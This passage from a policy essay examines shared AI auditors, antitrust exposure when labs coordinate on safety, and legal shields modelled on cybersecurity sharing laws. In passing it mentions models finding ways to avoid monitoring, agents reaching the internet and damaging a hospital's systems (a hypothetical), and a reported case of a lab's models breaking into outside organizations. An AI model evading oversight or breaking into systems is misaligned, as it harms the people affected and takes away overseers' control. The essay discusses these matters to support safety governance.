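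An auditor that works for several companies could also leak one company's secrets to another. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic keeps its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. METR's team at Anthropic is separated from its colleagues for the same reason. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it can also prevent METR's teams from sharing what they learn. If the team at Anthropic discovers a way for models to avoid monitoring, METR's team at OpenAI may not know about it when it examines a model that does the same thing.

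Attackers can also take information that an auditor would never disclose. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to get internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes neither incident revealed anything sensitive. It called both near misses and spent more on security afterward.

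A breach at an auditor does more damage when several labs share that auditor. Suppose four labs each use a different auditor, and each auditor has a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the labs all switch to one auditor with the same 2% risk, each lab's risk stays the same, but a single breach would reveal all four labs' secrets. The shared auditor would also be a more valuable target, which would probably attract more determined attackers and push the risk above 2%.

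A shared auditor's mistakes can also affect several labs at once. Irregular's faulty test, for instance, put models from several labs on the open internet. An auditor who doesn't know how to detect some kind of deception will miss it at every client, and each lab will take the others' clean results as confirmation of its own. Using at least two auditors with different methods would reduce this danger, but it would also let more people see the labs' secrets.

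Labs could agree in advance on what information from one client an auditor may share with another. A sensible list would include faults in test equipment, jailbreaks that work on several models, and ways for a model to escape monitoring, but the auditor would not name the lab where it found them. The list would exclude training methods, architecture and the scores of unreleased models. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so those two companies could try such a rule without waiting for the rest of the industry.

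## Legal protection for sharing: antitrust, liability and confidentiality

If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on what METR may pass between them, the agreement would draw scrutiny under American antitrust law because the two companies are competitors. Courts read the Sherman Act of 1890 as prohibiting agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them money can collect three times their loss, and can collect the full amount from any one participant. The Justice Department can also prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison. A lab's lawyers may therefore advise against an exchange that would probably be legal.

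### What competitors may not agree on

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without weighing these effects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists these as price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output.

Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. A society of professional engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. AI labs would be making a similar argument if they agreed to slow down on the grounds that racing leads to unsafe models.

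Sharing information about vulnerabilities carries the least antitrust risk. In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covered technical matters, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output, costs or strategic plans. The details of a jailbreak are similar technical information.

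Test results are harder to classify. A result for a released model gives a rival little information that it couldn't get by running the test itself. But a score for an unreleased model may reveal how good the next product will be and roughly when it will launch. Felstead (2026), a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models on each other in 2025. A wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

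An agreed delay in release is the most legally risky of the three, because a court could see it as a restriction of output. Felstead considers a coordinated pause possibly the most useful safety measure available, and also one of the hardest to defend in court. OpenAI's charter shows how similar a legal decision and a suspect agreement can be. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could legally stop competing on its own, but assisting the rival presumably needs the rival's consent, which would make it an agreement. The charter's conditions are so vague that the promise poses little legal risk until OpenAI acts on it.

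What labs do after sharing information can also increase their legal risk. Suppose one lab tells another about an alarming test result, and both then postpone their next models. Each may have decided independently, but a plaintiff could argue that the warning was an invitation to delay, which the other lab accepted by postponing. Labs would be safer if they kept records showing that each made its own decision.

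### The dispute over a waiver

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his September 12, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs in democratic countries agree on checkpoints. A model that showed a certain dangerous ability would have to pass safety tests before its developer took it further. The labs might also agree to limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express.

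Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to cooperation among airlines.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Lehane was describing talks about safety, most of which the rule of reason probably permits. Amodei also wanted competitors to limit how fast they develop AI, which is much harder to justify under existing law. OpenAI also had a reason to play down the antitrust problem, since asking for a waiver could have suggested that the talks already under way were illegal.

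Antitrust officials were skeptical of a waiver. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that request new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because both could protect them from new competitors. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same administration, said legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption.

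Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, said on September 17 that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab that had a concern, but none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

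Other critics fear a cartel. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and smaller technology companies questioned whether an antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest labs. Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). But an agreement could help the largest labs even if their request were sincere. If three labs postponed their next models by six months, each could keep selling its current one without worrying that the other two would soon offer something better. In exchange for the added safety, customers would wait longer for better models and perhaps pay higher prices.

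Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful collaboration, even if the labs would win. His later article proposes several remedies. One is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by its effects and can limit damages to the actual loss. Under that limit, labs whose illegal arrangement cost customers $100 million would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for those tied to a demonstrated risk, with a time limit and a review.

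The agencies could also act without Congress. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests restoring them with explicit protection for AI safety research. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so he may be more open to guidance than to a waiver. Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department would challenge a specific plan. In 2000, it told an electric power research group in such a letter that it had no plans to challenge the group's exchange of security information.

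The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published unsigned answers from a group of antitrust experts to a question about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. One thought regulators shouldn't weigh safety against lost competition, partly because *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* may forbid it. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the contributors, so the answers don't measure opinion among antitrust experts generally.

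Guidance can't stop private lawsuits or state enforcement. A court may find it persuasive but doesn't have to follow it. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit doesn't show that the companies made such an agreement, but labs can clearly face legal challenges from parties other than federal officials.

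### The Banks and Schiff provision

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption two months before Amodei's essay. They filed it as an amendment to the annual defense bill on July 13, 2026, and introduced a separate bill on July 23. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese theft and copying of American models. The bill's supporters include Google, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

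The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record for July 13, contains two exemptions. The first would let companies and other non-federal organizations exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, as long as they did so in good faith and exclusively to deal with those risks. The risks are:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
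- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these;
- theft or threatening use of AI by certain foreign adversaries, and some other unauthorized access, including copying a model through its answers.

The exemption would not protect a warning that a chatbot encourages users' delusions. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement has much the same gap.

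The second exemption would cover coordinated limits on the release, development, training or use of AI. Participants would have to notify the Attorney General in writing beforehand, describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but wouldn't need approval. The amendment would therefore permit the kind of agreement most at risk under antitrust law. In their announcement of the separate bill, the senators emphasize threat sharing and defense and don't mention agreed delays.

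Even with the amendment, a company could face a lawsuit and would have to prove that it qualified for the exemption. Only an "insubstantial part" of what it shared could serve another purpose. A cross-test that also compared how well two models write code might therefore not qualify. Recipients would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information.

Under the amendment, the first exemption doesn't permit price fixing, market division, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. The amendment doesn't list these exclusions for the second exemption, although coordinated delays would still have to serve only to reduce the listed risks. The 2015 cybersecurity law also excludes exchanges about future competitive planning. The AI amendment omits that exclusion, presumably because rivals can't agree on a delay without discussing their plans.

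Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), a nearly identical House amendment, would require notice to the FTC as well. Either agency could ask a court to stop an exchange that violated antitrust law if the agency found that the participants were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. That finding would also remove the exemption. This would give officials a way to stop abuse, but labs could never be sure they were protected. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so a smaller competitor might not learn that the leading labs had agreed to a delay.

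The antitrust exemption had not become law by early December 2026, and it was unclear whether it would survive. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year, and an unnamed source told Bloomberg in September that lawmakers had added the Banks and Schiff text to the bill. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* reports that lawmakers were still negotiating a final version in November. Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* shows that members of Congress were still disputing other parts of the bill around December 5.

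### How the 2015 cybersecurity law works

Companies have exchanged warnings about computer attacks for much longer. After a presidential directive in 1998, banks, power companies and other industries set up information sharing and analysis centers. A company that detects an attack can tell its industry's center, whose staff can warn the other members, including competitors, without naming the company.

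The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave these exchanges firmer legal protection. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a security vulnerability or a method of getting past a security control, and measures to defend against them. The act exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes. It also bars lawsuits against companies for sharing or receiving the information if they follow the act's rules, which include removing personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

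The act also generally bars federal, state and local governments from using indicators to regulate the lawful activities of the company that gave them to the federal government, or to bring an enforcement action over those activities. Officials may use the indicators to inform new security rules. The shared information is exempt from public-records requests.

The act creates no duty to warn anyone or to act on a warning. This provision addresses the fear that receiving a warning would create new legal duties for a company.

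Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant research exchanged between frontier labs, but recommends that Congress say so explicitly. The act fits attempts to steal a model well, but is a weaker fit for jailbreaks that seek biological weapons advice, because they needn't harm any computer system.

### What the government's reviews found

The act's results were disappointing, at least in the government's own exchange. The Department of Homeland Security runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes threat information between companies and agencies automatically. In September 2024, the department's inspector general reported that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017 and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One important federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns,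 and the service had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors.

In earlier reviews, the same office had criticized the quality of the information because many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to decide what to do. For instance, an internet address linked to an attack is much more useful with an explanation of who was using it and how.

The legal protections were in force throughout this decline, so they weren't enough to keep people sharing. In the repeated game, the act lowered the cost of sharing (c) but did little to raise the benefit to the recipient (b). The figures don't cover private exchanges, including most of what passes through the industry centers. Companies may have preferred these private exchanges to the government's service.

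Congress also hasn't made the protection dependable. It let the act lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it in November until January 30, 2026, and then extended it to September 30, 2026. A company can't easily build a sharing program on protection that may end within months. At each deadline, its lawyers have to check whether the act has been renewed before the company sends another warning. These repeated deadlines are a reason to make any AI exemption last longer.

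### Compulsory reports of cyberattacks

In 2022, Congress added compulsory reporting through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered companies in areas such as energy, finance and health care will have to report serious cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. A large AI developer might be covered as part of the information technology industry, but the act covers attacks on computer systems, not dangerous behavior by a model.

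CIRCIA protects the company that reports. Nobody can sue it for submitting a report, and courts can't admit as evidence the report or any drafts and other documents created only to prepare it. Governments generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained solely through the report, unless they accept these reports in place of their own. The company also keeps any legal privilege it had, such as the confidentiality of advice from its lawyers.

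The agency must also publish anonymized findings every quarter and, after a significant incident, share with the companies ways to prevent similar ones. California's office for AI incidents publishes its summary only once a year.

The reporting duty starts only when the agency's final rule takes effect. The agency published a proposed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organizations. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026. Even on that schedule, the first mandatory reports would come more than four years after Congress passed the act. If a federal reporting law for AI took as long, labs would replace several generations of models before reporting began.

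### Three separate protections

People often discuss "safe harbors" as if one provision could make sharing safe, but a lab faces three different legal obstacles.

| Protection | Fear it removes | 2015 cybersecurity law | CIRCIA | Banks and Schiff amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | That the exchange itself is illegal collusion | Yes, for cyber threats | No; reports go to the government | Yes, for listed AI risks, including agreed delays |
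| Civil liability | That someone will sue over the disclosure or use it as evidence | Bars suits over the sharing itself | Bars suits over the report and keeps it out of evidence | No |
| Regulatory use | That officials will punish the company using what it disclosed | Limits use of indicators given to the government | Limits use of reports | No |

An antitrust exemption would help a lab that wants to agree on a release date with a rival, but not a lab that is afraid to describe a break-in because the victim may sue. It also wouldn't have prevented the state inquiries that OpenAI faced after the Hugging Face incident, because those inquiries didn't concern collusion. The 2015 law's liability shield bars lawsuits against a company for sending a competitor a proper warning about a flaw, but it doesn't stop someone harmed by the flaw from using that warning as evidence of what the company knew.

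The earlier model shows why removing one obstacle may not be enough. In its last example, legal exposure raised the cost of sharing from 2 to 3, which raised the threshold for δ, the weight on the next round, to 0.86. Suppose, using invented numbers, that antitrust risk accounts for 0.2 of that increase in cost, lawsuits for 0.5 and regulators for 0.3. An antitrust exemption alone would lower the threshold to 0.82. Adding protection from lawsuits would lower it to 0.73, and adding protection from regulators would lower it to 0.67. Two labs with a δ of 0.70 would therefore need all three. For an agreed delay, antitrust would account for much more of the risk, so an exemption would make a bigger difference.

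### Protecting the report but not the conduct

Broad legal protection could help companies hide negligence. Suppose a lab ignores repeated alerts that its agents are getting onto the internet, and one agent then damages a hospital's systems. If reporting the failure to a sharing center made everything connected with it confidential, the lab could report it to keep evidence from the hospital. Patients' lawyers made the same objection to legal privilege for hospitals' safety records.

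Lawmakers can avoid this by protecting the report while still allowing penalties for the underlying conduct. CIRCIA does so explicitly. A court can't see the report but can see any document the company would have had anyway. In the hospital example, the original alerts, test records and staff messages would remain available, and a regulator that obtained them independently could still impose a fine. Aviation has a similar rule, in that the FAA can still use its other evidence after a pilot reports to NASA.

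A victim's legal right to a sharing center's records is useful only if the victim knows there is something to look for. In July 2026, two of the organizations that Anthropic's models had broken into hadn't noticed until the company contacted them. If Anthropic had told only a confidential sharing center, they could have had that right but no reason to use it. A liability shield for AI developers should therefore come with a duty to notify anyone a model has harmed, even if the developer has already warned its competitors.

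It can also be hard to tell which documents are protected. An engineer's account of a failure may serve both to fix the fault and to inform other labs. CIRCIA protects only documents created solely for the report, so a court could probably obtain that account. This rule makes it difficult to hide ordinary records, but it could also lead lawyers to tell engineers to write less down. A lab could reduce the problem by keeping its usual incident records and preparing a separate technical warning for other labs that describes the fault and the remedy without assigning blame.
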